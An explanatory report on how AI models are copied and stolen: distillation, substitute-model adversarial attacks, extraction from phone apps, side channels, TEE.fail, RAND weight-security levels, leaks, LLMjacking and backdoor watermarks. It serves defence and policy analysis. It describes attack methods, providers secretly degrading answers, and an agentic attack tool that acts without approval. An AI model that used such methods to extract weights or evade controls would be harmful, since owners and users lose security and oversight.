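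Developers can also hide the chain of thought and show only the answer or a short summary. This deprives an imitator of the most useful training material, but it also makes the answer harder for an honest user to check. An imitator can still ask for an explanation afterward, as DeepSeek allegedly did when it asked models to imagine the reasoning behind an answer they had already given and write it out step by step. That explanation may differ from the model's actual reasoning, but a student model can learn from any sound explanation.

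The most controversial recommendation is to alter the answers sent to an account that the provider strongly suspects. The provider can vary the style, give a different but correct line of reasoning, reduce the depth of the reasoning or send the question to a weaker model. The agencies advise against telling the suspect, who could then switch accounts. They say providers should inform legitimate safety researchers of such changes, but providers must first be able to recognise those researchers.

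A change of style does almost no harm to a wrongly suspected customer, but a weaker model could do a lot, for example if a programmer relies on it to find a security flaw. The customer can't easily notice the downgrade because the answer still looks normal. A distillation company can detect it more easily by sending the same question through several accounts and comparing the results, and the advisory describes quality checks that look for altered answers. The downgrade would therefore work best against small operators who don't check.

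These measures make distillation more expensive, but a model that answers the public will always supply some training material. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also threatened sanctions. Writing after the April memorandum, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories.

### Rehearsing an attack on a copy

A copy can also help an attacker create inputs that the original model gets wrong. The fast gradient sign method for creating them requires a model's weights, but an attacker who can only send queries can build a substitute and use its weights instead.

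Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the labels that the target returned:

1. They collected a small set of inputs and asked the target to label them.
2. They trained a substitute network on those labels.
3. They changed each input slightly in the direction that most affected the substitute's answer. This produced new inputs that revealed more about where the target's labels changed.
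4. They asked the target to label the new inputs, retrained the substitute, and repeated the process.
5. They calculated adversarial examples on the finished substitute and sent them to the target.

A network hosted by a company called MetaMind misread 84.24% of the inputs that had been altered to fool a copy of it. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a more efficient version of the attack, which needed only 800 queries to mislead a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. These were simple classifiers by today's standards, and the attack's success rate depends heavily on how much the attacker may change each input. The experiments show that a copy can be used for an attack if it makes mistakes similar to the original's, even if it isn't good enough to sell.

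Rehearsing on a substitute model also makes an attack harder to detect. An attacker who experiments on a live spam filter sends it hundreds of failed messages, which its operator may notice. With a substitute, the attacker can test messages privately and send only the one most likely to get through. A similar approach may work on the language models that courts use, since Maloyan and Namiot's attacks on AI judges often worked on more than one model.

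White-box access to a copy can also expose the people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues studied a face recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An earlier attack reconstructed recognisable faces by querying such a model directly, and would have needed about 800,000 queries for all 40. Tramèr's team instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed the faces from the copy, so the provider would have seen about a twentieth of the traffic. The results looked the same as those from the original.

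All of this requires a model the attacker can query. Anyone can send inputs to a public chatbot, but the camera system on a train or the runway detector in an aircraft does not accept queries over the internet. To rehearse an attack on one of those systems, an attacker has to get hold of the equipment or its software.

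## Copying a model out of an app or device

Developers often ship a model inside the product because tasks such as recognising a phone owner's face or reading road signs from a car can't always wait for an answer from a distant server. Anyone who buys the product then has the model's weights and can examine them for as long as they like.

As with other software, the developer pays once to make a model, and each further copy costs almost nothing. The copy works exactly as well as the original, unlike a distilled model. In one respect a model is easier to pirate than an ordinary program. The parts of a program depend on each other, but an image model takes in a picture and returns a label, and common file formats let other developers load it into their own software. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a study of phone apps, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that more than 81% of the apps contained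 models an attacker could use directly.

### Copying, overuse and rebuilding

The simplest form of piracy is to copy the model file and run it in another product. The pirate doesn't need to know how the model works.

A company can also run a model beyond what its licence allows, for example by installing it on more devices than it paid for. Many app developers buy face or text recognition from specialist suppliers, who provide a licence file with the model. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies shared. Some of these companies may have had permission, but the researchers thought many probably did not.

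A competitor may instead train the stolen weights further on its own data. This changes the weights slightly and makes the rival product harder to recognise as a copy. Sun and colleagues found shared models by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight changes the checksum, so this method would miss a retrained copy. Owners can use other marks to identify a retrained copy.

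### What surveys of phone apps found

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Their software found models in 1,468 of them, or about 3%. In a test on 219 apps known to use machine learning, it missed 30, so the true number was probably somewhat higher.

To find out which models were encrypted, the researchers measured how unpredictable the bytes in each file were, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score almost 8 because they look random, while ordinary model files typically score between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 apps, or 41%, had no protection, and anyone could get their models by downloading and unpacking the apps. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models protected them, compared with 66% in one Chinese store.

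The researchers then tried to recover protected models from 82 apps by running the apps on their own phones. In most cases they never reached the function that used the model, often because the app required a local bank account or phone number. They reached it in 29 apps and recovered models from 18 of those. The paper gives this as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. The sample was small and not random, but 347 apps used the recovered models.

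*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a more recent and much larger survey, which covered more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Taking models directly from app packages worked for 48.81% of all models, and for 33.83% when each model was counted only once. These figures can't show whether protection has improved since 2020, because Sun and colleagues counted unprotected apps and the later survey counted extracted models. The review also describes DeMistify, a tool that extracts models and automatically writes the code to reuse them. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 82.73%.

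Phone apps are easier to survey than cars or security cameras because researchers can download thousands of apps for free but have to buy or borrow each device. But the same problem exists in those devices. *BarraCUDA* (2023), a study of leaks from graphics processors, lists smart cameras, self-driving vehicles and drones as devices that give an attacker physical access to a trained model.

### From storage to use

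Encryption protects a model well while it is stored, but the phone has to undo it before running the model:

| Stage | The model | The key |
|---|---|---|
| The app is installed | Encrypted in storage | Hidden in the app, or on the supplier's server |
| The user opens the camera function | Encrypted, copied into memory | The app finds or downloads it |
| The app decrypts the model | Readable in memory | Readable in memory |
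| The model processes pictures | Readable in memory | No longer needed |
| The user closes the function | Readable until the phone erases or overwrites it | No longer needed |

The third stage is unavoidable because the phone needs the true weights to run the model. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the developer disguises it by adding a secret key of 7, so the file contains 7.5. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.6, the phone has to calculate 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If it used the disguised weight, it would get 4.5 and the model's answer would be nonsense. It must subtract the key first, and at that moment both the key and the true weight are in memory. Real encryption scrambles numbers far more thoroughly, but the problem is the same. Homomorphic encryption can calculate with encrypted numbers directly, but it is still much too slow for most models on a phone.

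The owner of a phone can take full control of it and watch what an app loads. Sun and colleagues captured 12 of the 15 models they describe in detail just before the app released the memory, while it still held the readable weights. Erasing the weights sooner would give a thief less time, but they must stay readable while the model is running.

Extra layers of encryption did not stop the researchers either. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into a single file and encrypted that file again. The phone had to remove both layers to check a customer's face, and the researchers then recovered the models. A malware detector left its model unencrypted but encrypted the list of more than 1,000 features the model needed as input. The app decrypted the list to use it, so the researchers recovered that too.

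*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered a model from SafetyCore, a Google component that checks images on Android phones for nudity. The model was stored unencrypted. Encryption would have made the theft harder but not prevented it, because an attacker could have intercepted the model while it was loading.

### Licence checks and disguised models

Some suppliers' software checks for a valid licence before it decrypts the model. With an offline licence, the check happens entirely on the phone, so the supplier cannot count how many devices use the model. With an online licence, each device has to register with the supplier first, which makes overuse easier to detect.

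Sun and colleagues found that many developers shipped the licence file inside the app without protecting it, so another company could copy it. Even a perfect licence check only controls whether the software decrypts the model. A thief who takes the decrypted weights from a properly licensed phone can run them elsewhere without passing the check.

Developers also disguise models by removing layer names or compiling the whole model into program code. This makes a model harder to understand, but a thief who can copy the program that runs it may not need to understand it. Compiling does hinder standard extraction tools, because the compiler merges layers and hides where one calculation ends and the next begins. *NeuroDeX* (2025) is one of several methods that try to reverse the process. Disguise therefore mostly delays a thief, which can still be worthwhile if the developer replaces the model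 every few months.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine. If an app decrypted and ran its model there, even someone with full control of the phone's other software should be unable to read the weights.

Speed is the main obstacle to running a whole model inside a phone's trusted environment. Many models run on a graphics processor, which a trusted environment usually can't use easily or efficiently. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, 797 apps, or 54% of those with models, used graphics processors. Moving the whole model into the trusted environment could make a camera app too slow for people to want to use.

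Developers have therefore tried splitting models, keeping some layers in the trusted environment and running the others in ordinary memory, where the graphics processor can reach them. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) found that existing ways of doing this still leaked information.

A split model leaks partly because few developers train a model from scratch. They usually download a public model and train it a little further for their own purpose. Suppose the finished model has 10 million weights and the developer hides 1 million of them. A thief can copy the other 9 million exactly, fill the gap with weights from the public model, and then train those weights on the device's answers. The hidden weights are often close to the public ones, so this takes much less work than distilling a model from scratch.

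*No Privacy Left Outside* proposes splitting the model before the private training starts. The developer leaves the public model unchanged in ordinary memory and trains separate private layers that stay in the protected area. A thief who copies the exposed part gets only what was already available to download. In tests this improved privacy with little loss of accuracy, though the private layers still depend on the protected area being secure.

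Other schemes disguise the weights in ordinary memory and undo the disguise inside the trusted environment. Suppose three weights are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6, and the developer multiplies them by a secret number, 5, to get 1, −2 and 3. Their proportions stay the same, so if a row of the public model contains 0.21, −0.39 and 0.6, a thief can match the two rows and work out that the secret number is about 5. ArrowCloak was designed to hide this kind of similarity, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke it by using the low rank of the disguised weights.

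### Reading a model's design from a chip's emissions

A chip gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the calculations it is doing. *TPUXtract*, by a team at North Carolina State University, used these signals to work out the design of models running on Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip for small devices.

The attack recovered each layer's type and size, along with other settings such as how an image filter moves across a picture. The researchers tested it on the well-known image models MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. They needed physical access to the device and, according to Nelson's report in Dark Reading, equipment worth many thousands of dollars.

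They worked out one layer at a time by comparing its signal with signals from layers they had built themselves. This keeps the number of guesses manageable. Suppose a network has 20 layers, each with 50 possible combinations of settings. Guessing the whole design at once would mean choosing among 50²⁰ possibilities, a number with 34 digits. Working layer by layer takes at most 1,000 comparisons.

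The attack recovered a model's design settings with 99.91% accuracy. The AlphaGalileo press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, says the technique recreated a stolen model with that accuracy, which makes the result sound like a working copy. Claburn reports in The Register that the attacker would need a further step to obtain the weights, such as querying the model.

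Weights can also leak through signals, as *BarraCUDA* showed for graphics processors of the kind used in small devices. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered the inputs to a model running on an Edge TPU. Such a leak could expose information about users, such as a scan from a medical device or a face from a door camera.

For most AI models on phones, this kind of attack would be a waste of money, because a thief can copy the model file from memory. It makes more sense against a sealed device that never exposes its software, particularly if thousands of other devices contain the same model.

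### TEE.fail and protected graphics processors

Some companies sell models that run on a customer's own servers. Newer server processors from Intel and AMD, and some graphics processors from Nvidia, have trusted execution environments large enough for this. The model's owner can send the weights in encrypted form and release the key only to a machine that proves it is genuine. The proof, called attestation, works roughly as follows:

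1. The customer's machine records which software it is running and whether its protections are switched on.
2. It signs this record with a secret attestation key that belongs to the processor.
3. The model's owner checks the signature and sends the key for the weights.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected environment.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on this arrangement. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the data passing between them. The device cost less than $1,000 and used ordinary electronic parts, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker must open the server, which is easy for a customer who owns it.

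The data in memory was encrypted, but if the processor wrote the same value to the same place twice, the encrypted version was the same both times. By looking for such repetitions, the researchers extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including attestation keys in some cases.

Someone with an attestation key can sign a false record. The model's owner then sends the weights to an ordinary computer, whose memory the customer can read, believing that it is a protected environment. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermined the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, allowing an attacker to run AI workloads without it. The graphics processor depends on the processor beside it for part of the proof, so the attack did not require breaking Nvidia's chip.

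Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both consider attacks that involve physically tampering with the memory to be outside the scope of these features. That may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but it is inadequate for a company that ships a valuable model to a customer it does not trust, since that customer has the server. TEE.fail targets server processors with a recent type of memory, and does not show that the smaller trusted environments in phones fail in the same way.

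### How much a copied model costs its owner

A thief who copies a model avoids the cost of licensing or developing one. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an offline licence from the Chinese supplier Face++ cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year. They estimate that developing a comparable model would cost about $772,000, including $725,000 to pay five engineers for a year.

The licence fee is a better guide to the owner's loss than the cost of building the model, because a company that could legally rent the model would rarely build its own. The owner loses the fee only if the thief would otherwise have paid it. SenseTime, another supplier, had eight text recognition models that each appeared in an average of 21 apps, and its revenue in 2019 was $750 million. If 21 customers each stopped paying a $10,000 fee, SenseTime would lose $210,000, or about 0.03% of that revenue. If the fee were $200,000,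 it would lose $4.2 million, or about 0.6%. A large supplier could survive either loss, but a small company that depends on one model for its income might not.

Pirated copies also miss safety updates. If a supplier discovers that its face recognition model accepts a photograph held up to the camera, it can send a corrected model to its customers, but it can't warn people using pirated copies because it doesn't know who they are. Those people may not know that the copies are pirated. A patient who logs in to a medical app, for example, can't tell where its face recognition came from.

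A thief with white-box access to a model can use it to mislead other devices that run the same model, which probably causes more serious harm than lost fees. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) argues that existing protections do little to stop this. In the 2020 survey, 872 apps used models that check whether a live person is in front of the camera, and 81 of those apps shared the same model. More than 100 apps with on-device models offered banking or loans. Someone who learned to fool one shared model might be able to borrow money in other people's names through several apps.

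A thief can also alter the model and put it back. *SoK*, a review of mobile AI security by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an attacker who adds a backdoor to a traffic sign app. But the attacker must then get the altered app onto someone else's phone. Huang and colleagues conclude that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions of this kind, and that existing defences are only partial.

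These risks give owners good reasons to add locks. In equipment that people depend on, though, a lock can do harm of its own.

### The locked trains in Poland

A dispute over Polish trains shows what a software lock can cost. It involved no AI, only conventional control software.

In 2017 the manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in Lower Silesia. When the trains were due for a major inspection in 2021, the railway chose an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), over Newag. SPS did the work, but the trains would not start. According to RailTarget, a working train also stopped when SPS coupled it to a stranded train to tow it away, and another Impuls failed in a similar way at a workshop in Szczecin.

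More than half of the trains were eventually out of service. The railway had to change its timetable and find replacement trains, while SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand zloty a day. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out what was wrong.

Dragon Sector reported that the control software contained deliberate locks. According to *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (Spider's Web, 2026), one lock counted the days a train stood still and disabled the train after too many, as would happen during a long inspection. Another used satellite positioning to recognise when a train was at an independent workshop and disable it there.

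In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), Newag denies ever introducing anything meant to cause failures or prevent competitors from servicing its trains. It says it had no motive, since maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It blames SPS for taking on the work without the necessary software and licence, and argues that if outsiders have interfered with a train's control system, the train should leave service until the licence holder has checked it.

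That safety argument would be stronger if the researchers had changed the software. Dragon Sector said in a statement reported by Railway Technology that all the trains still ran the original version. Woźniak writes in *Newag admits* that the company acknowledged in its lawsuit that the researchers had not modified the software. Newag still objects that they broke its protections, decompiled the code and swapped computers between trains.

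Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts. In Warsaw, where the trial opened on 28 August 2024, it wants more than 6.4 million zloty (about €1.5 million) for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition. In Gdańsk it wants more than 5.1 million zloty, mainly for damage to its reputation. Both cases were still undecided in March 2026. Poland's competition authority opened an inquiry into Newag's practices, according to Spider's Web, although Newag says the authority declined to start antitrust proceedings in 2022.

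Whoever wins, the trains stood still for reasons unrelated to worn brakes or broken motors. A licence check on an AI obstacle detector could also stop trains by mistake. If a railway started 200 trains a day and the check wrongly rejected one start in 10,000, it would strand a train about every 50 days. Disabling the detector on a moving train would be worse. A safer design would check the licence in the depot, warn the operator well before it expires, and never interrupt a journey, although this would give a pirate a few more days of free use.

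## Stealing weights and access from the servers that run a model

A developer who runs a model only on its own servers does not need to protect the weights on customers' devices, because customers never receive them. To steal the weights, a thief has to break into the servers, recruit someone who works there, or find a copy that the developer has given to someone else. Running the model through another customer's account is much easier.

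### What the weights give a thief

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights are worth so much effort to steal. They combine the results of everything the developer spent on data, computing and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Using a finished model costs far less. RAND put the figure at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so a thief could produce a million words for less than $7.

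The thief also needs the model's design, but may be able to infer it from how the weights are arranged. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, but a company or government could rent or buy enough servers.

A developer can restrict a hosted model by training it to refuse certain requests and by using separate programs to check requests and answers and to block customers who misuse the service. A thief who takes only the weights can run the model without those programs and can remove the refusals with further training. The developer can't see how the thief uses the model or take the model back.

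### Nine groups of attack routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security companies and AI developers, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers have already used most of them against some computer system, though not necessarily an AI company's. RAND sorts them into nine groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software that the owner has not updated |
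| Misusing existing credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
| Going around the main defences | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | Model extraction |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping on a connection |
| Physical access | Breaking into a data centre |
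| Supply chain attacks | Tampering with equipment before the developer buys it |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Only one group of attacks depends on the target being an AI system, and the others would work against any company with a valuable file. A strong defence against one group does little against the rest. For example, guards at a data centre can't protect a second copy of the weights that a researcher has left on a poorly secured server.

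The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for five grades of attacker. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weakest grades but higher for at least one of the two strongest, which are mainly state hacking groups. A company that prepares only for criminals could therefore overlook all eight.

The scores apply to a single operation against an average technology company with basic security, and repeated attempts improve the odds. If each operation had a 10% chance of success, 20 independent operations would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers and ordinary digital break-ins, but much less about what the strongest states can do.

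### Five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each grade of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, records of who had access | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
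| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limits on outgoing data, built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage with no connection to outside networks, except for models in use | 8 |

SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 deals with them partly by reducing how many people can access the weights. Some of the experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that better software could ease the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy the file. The experts agreed much more about the value of protected processors,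 although *TEE.fail* later showed how physical tampering can defeat some of them.

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It gave no date for reaching SL5, but warned that some measures could take years and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. SL5 is therefore a target for planning and can't guarantee safety.

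*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first version of a detailed standard for data centres. A developer can use it to decide what to build, but its publication is not evidence that anyone has built what it describes.

### Where the developers stand

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. The speaker added that no company states its level publicly, so the estimate is one person's judgement. If it is right, most developers can stop an opportunistic hacker but can't count on stopping a determined insider, and a state would have a good chance of success.

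Some individual security measures are public. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic limits the data that can leave its systems. RAND places hardware limits of this kind at SL4, but having one measure from a level is little evidence that a developer has the others. For example, Anthropic could have excellent limits on outgoing data and still be vulnerable to a bribed employee.

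Outside checks are difficult for two reasons. Developers have to keep some details of their defences secret, because a full description would help an attacker. RAND also warns that experts can disagree about whether a real system meets a given security level. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company encrypts its weights, but it would be much harder to confirm that the company could keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

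### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. RAND cites press reports on both leaks and counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

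Both leaks began with copies that the developer had handed out, so better protection of its own servers would not have prevented them. Each additional recipient has their own computers, employees and passwords, and a single careless recipient can expose the weights.

The LLaMA leak probably did limited harm, because Meta released the next version for anyone to download that July. But a leak takes the decision to release a model away from its developer. If Meta had found a dangerous ability in the first version, it could not have withdrawn the leaked copies.

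### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known criminal case concerns documents about AI hardware and software, and the material described includes no model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, and downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he left in December 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

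Reports give different figures for the amount he took, partly because they count different things. The 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* says prosecutors cited more than 500 at the trial. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives about 14,000 pages, of which 105, or less than 1%, contained trade secrets.

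While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founded another, Zhisuan. According to Mint, a Zhisuan document included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's identity card at Google to make it look as if Ding was at work while he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first American conviction for economic espionage related to AI. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI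 secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six months in prison, which Chhabria considered too lenient. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

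The defence argued that many Google employees and contractors could read the documents and that nobody had shown Ding profited from them. The jury rejected both arguments, but wide access makes this kind of theft hard to prevent. Employees need technical documents to do their jobs, whereas very few need to copy a whole set of weights.

Know-how can also leak without anyone copying a file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal a new training method. They cite research finding that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor with methods two years out of date would need eight times as much computing for the same result.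 Their main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it, although this makes it harder for researchers to work together.

### Thefts that may go unnoticed

No confirmed public report from 2025 or 2026 describes the theft of a leading closed model's weights. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that a breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

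The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so the owner may have no reason to suspect a theft. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody published the weights. A government that stole a model for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might prefer not to announce it even if it found out.

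Many of RAND's experts who worked in national security similarly said that most of the major state hacking operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also cites evidence that the most persistent attackers usually remain undetected for years. A theft in 2025 might therefore not become known until the end of the decade, when the stolen model would be long out of date.

Such thefts may also be rare. A company that wants a competitive product can distil a model, use one that its developer has published, or hire people who know how to build one. These options are easier than breaking into a well-guarded data centre, and the last two are usually legal. A government that wants a model without safeguards has more reason to steal the weights, but it is also the thief most likely to go undetected.

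### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a large model gives its owner one advantage. The time t needed to copy it depends on its size S and the rate r at which data can leave:

t = S / r

If only one megabyte can leave a server each second, copying a terabyte from it takes about 11.6 days. At 100 megabytes a second, it takes less than three hours.

A limit on the total data leaving a data centre works even if nobody knows how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. That would be 1% of a one-terabyte model. A limit on transfer speed just delays the thief, so it helps only if somebody notices the theft and stops it in time.

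Honest customers also need data to leave the servers. A page of 3,000 characters is about 3 kilobytes, so one megabyte a second is enough for more than 300 pages of text a second, but pictures and video need far more. RAND's experts argued more heatedly about limiting outbound data than about most measures. Some thought a limit would be very effective and hardly affect customers, while others thought it would seriously harm legitimate use without stopping a thief.

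*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the model's answers before they leave the servers. Text generally compresses better than weights, so the owner could set a lower limit on outgoing data without sending customers less. If compression made the answers a tenth as large, the limit could fall to 0.1 megabytes a second, and copying a terabyte would take 116 days. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would write the full answers and send the stronger model short questions. Very little data would then need to leave the stronger model's servers.

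*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that compressing the weights makes theft more feasible, so an owner who calculates the delay from the model's full size will overestimate it. The limit also fails if it covers only some of the connections out of the building, if a less protected copy exists elsewhere, or if an insider can raise the limit or carry a storage device out.

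Other measures can fill some of these gaps. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends checking the identity of people with special access and allowing a message to leave only if it answers a request from outside. The second measure stops a compromised server from sending data that no one outside requested, but a thief could still pose as a customer and send requests. So the paper also recommends checking customers' identities and monitoring the traffic.

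These measures do not stop distillation, which uses the answers the owner meant to send, and they do little to protect documents. If the 14,000 pages in the Ding case took up 0.1 megabytes each, they could all be sent in about 23 minutes under a limit of one megabyte a second.

### Running a model at someone else's expense

Many criminals have no use for a terabyte of weights because they would need expensive servers to run them. Instead, they can use a model through a stolen key or an unprotected server and leave the owner to pay. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) it targets.

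A key is a string of characters that a customer's program sends with each request so the provider knows whom to charge. An exposed server may not require one. Many companies and hobbyists run openly published models on their own machines, and some accidentally let anyone on the internet use them. Sysdig, a security company, cites researchers who found about 175,000 exposed copies of Ollama, a popular program for running such models, in more than 130 countries. The figure measures opportunities for misuse, and many of the machines may be too slow to be worth hijacking.

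In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files. The requests show how quickly an unprotected server attracts attention, but they don't measure how many real servers criminals have hijacked.

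One group sent the decoy the complete instructions for its automated attack tool. The tool was meant to use the hijacked model to choose targets, break into them, steal passwords and data, and install software that earns cryptocurrency for the attackers. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out.

The owner of a hijacked model can lose a lot of money this way. If each of the 100,000 steps used 5,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens, a full run would cost $5,000. Someone who runs a model on their own server pays for the electricity, and their legitimate users get slower service. The victims of the attack may also trace it to the owner's account first, while the attackers stay anonymous.

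Criminals now sell stolen access to models. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation in which one part searched for exposed models, another checked that they worked, and a marketplace resold access to more than 30 providers. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day.

Google's security researchers found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. That promise makes sense only if the seller has a steady supply of stolen accounts, so blocking accounts one at a time may do little to reduce the trade.

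LB.ua also reports that some criminals and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said one case involved a Chinese espionage group. The same method could help a thief who has stolen a large model but lacks the hardware to run it.

Owners can prevent much of this by requiring a login on every server, keeping keys out of shared files, and setting a spending limit for each key. If a key were stolen on Friday evening and cancelled on Monday morning, a limit of $100 a day would cap the loss at about $400. The limit would also cut off the owner's programs once the thief had used up the day's allowance.

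## Proving that a model was copied, and the law against it

An owner who suspects that a rival is selling a copy of their model has to prove it. Checksums no longer match once the rival has trained the copy further, and the owner can't compare them if the rival keeps the file on a server and sells only the answers. In either case, the owner can look for a watermark, which they added to the model, or a fingerprint, which is a trait the model already had.

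### A watermark made of secret pictures

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, turned a backdoor into a mark of ownership. The method works as follows:

1. The owner collects 100 abstract pictures that have nothing to do with the model's task and picks a label for each at random. One swirl of colour, for example, might get the label "automobile".
2. During training, the owner adds two of these pictures to each small batch of ordinary ones, until the model gives the chosen labels.
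3. The owner publishes a commitment, a dated code calculated from the pictures and labels. Nobody can work out the pictures from the code, and the owner can't swap them later without the code ceasing to match.
4. When a suspicious model appears, the owner sends it the secret pictures and counts how many get the chosen labels.

The mark did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a marked model labeled 93.81% of them correctly and an unmarked one 93.42%. The marked model gave the chosen label for all 100 secret pictures, while the unmarked one did so for 7. With 100 categories instead of ten, the unmarked model gave the chosen label for only one secret picture.

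### The odds of a chance match

Suppose an owner tests a suspicious ten-category model with 20 secret pictures, and 18 get the chosen label. The owner picked the labels at random, so an unrelated model has a 1 in 10 chance of matching each one, however it reads the picture. The probability of exactly k matches is:

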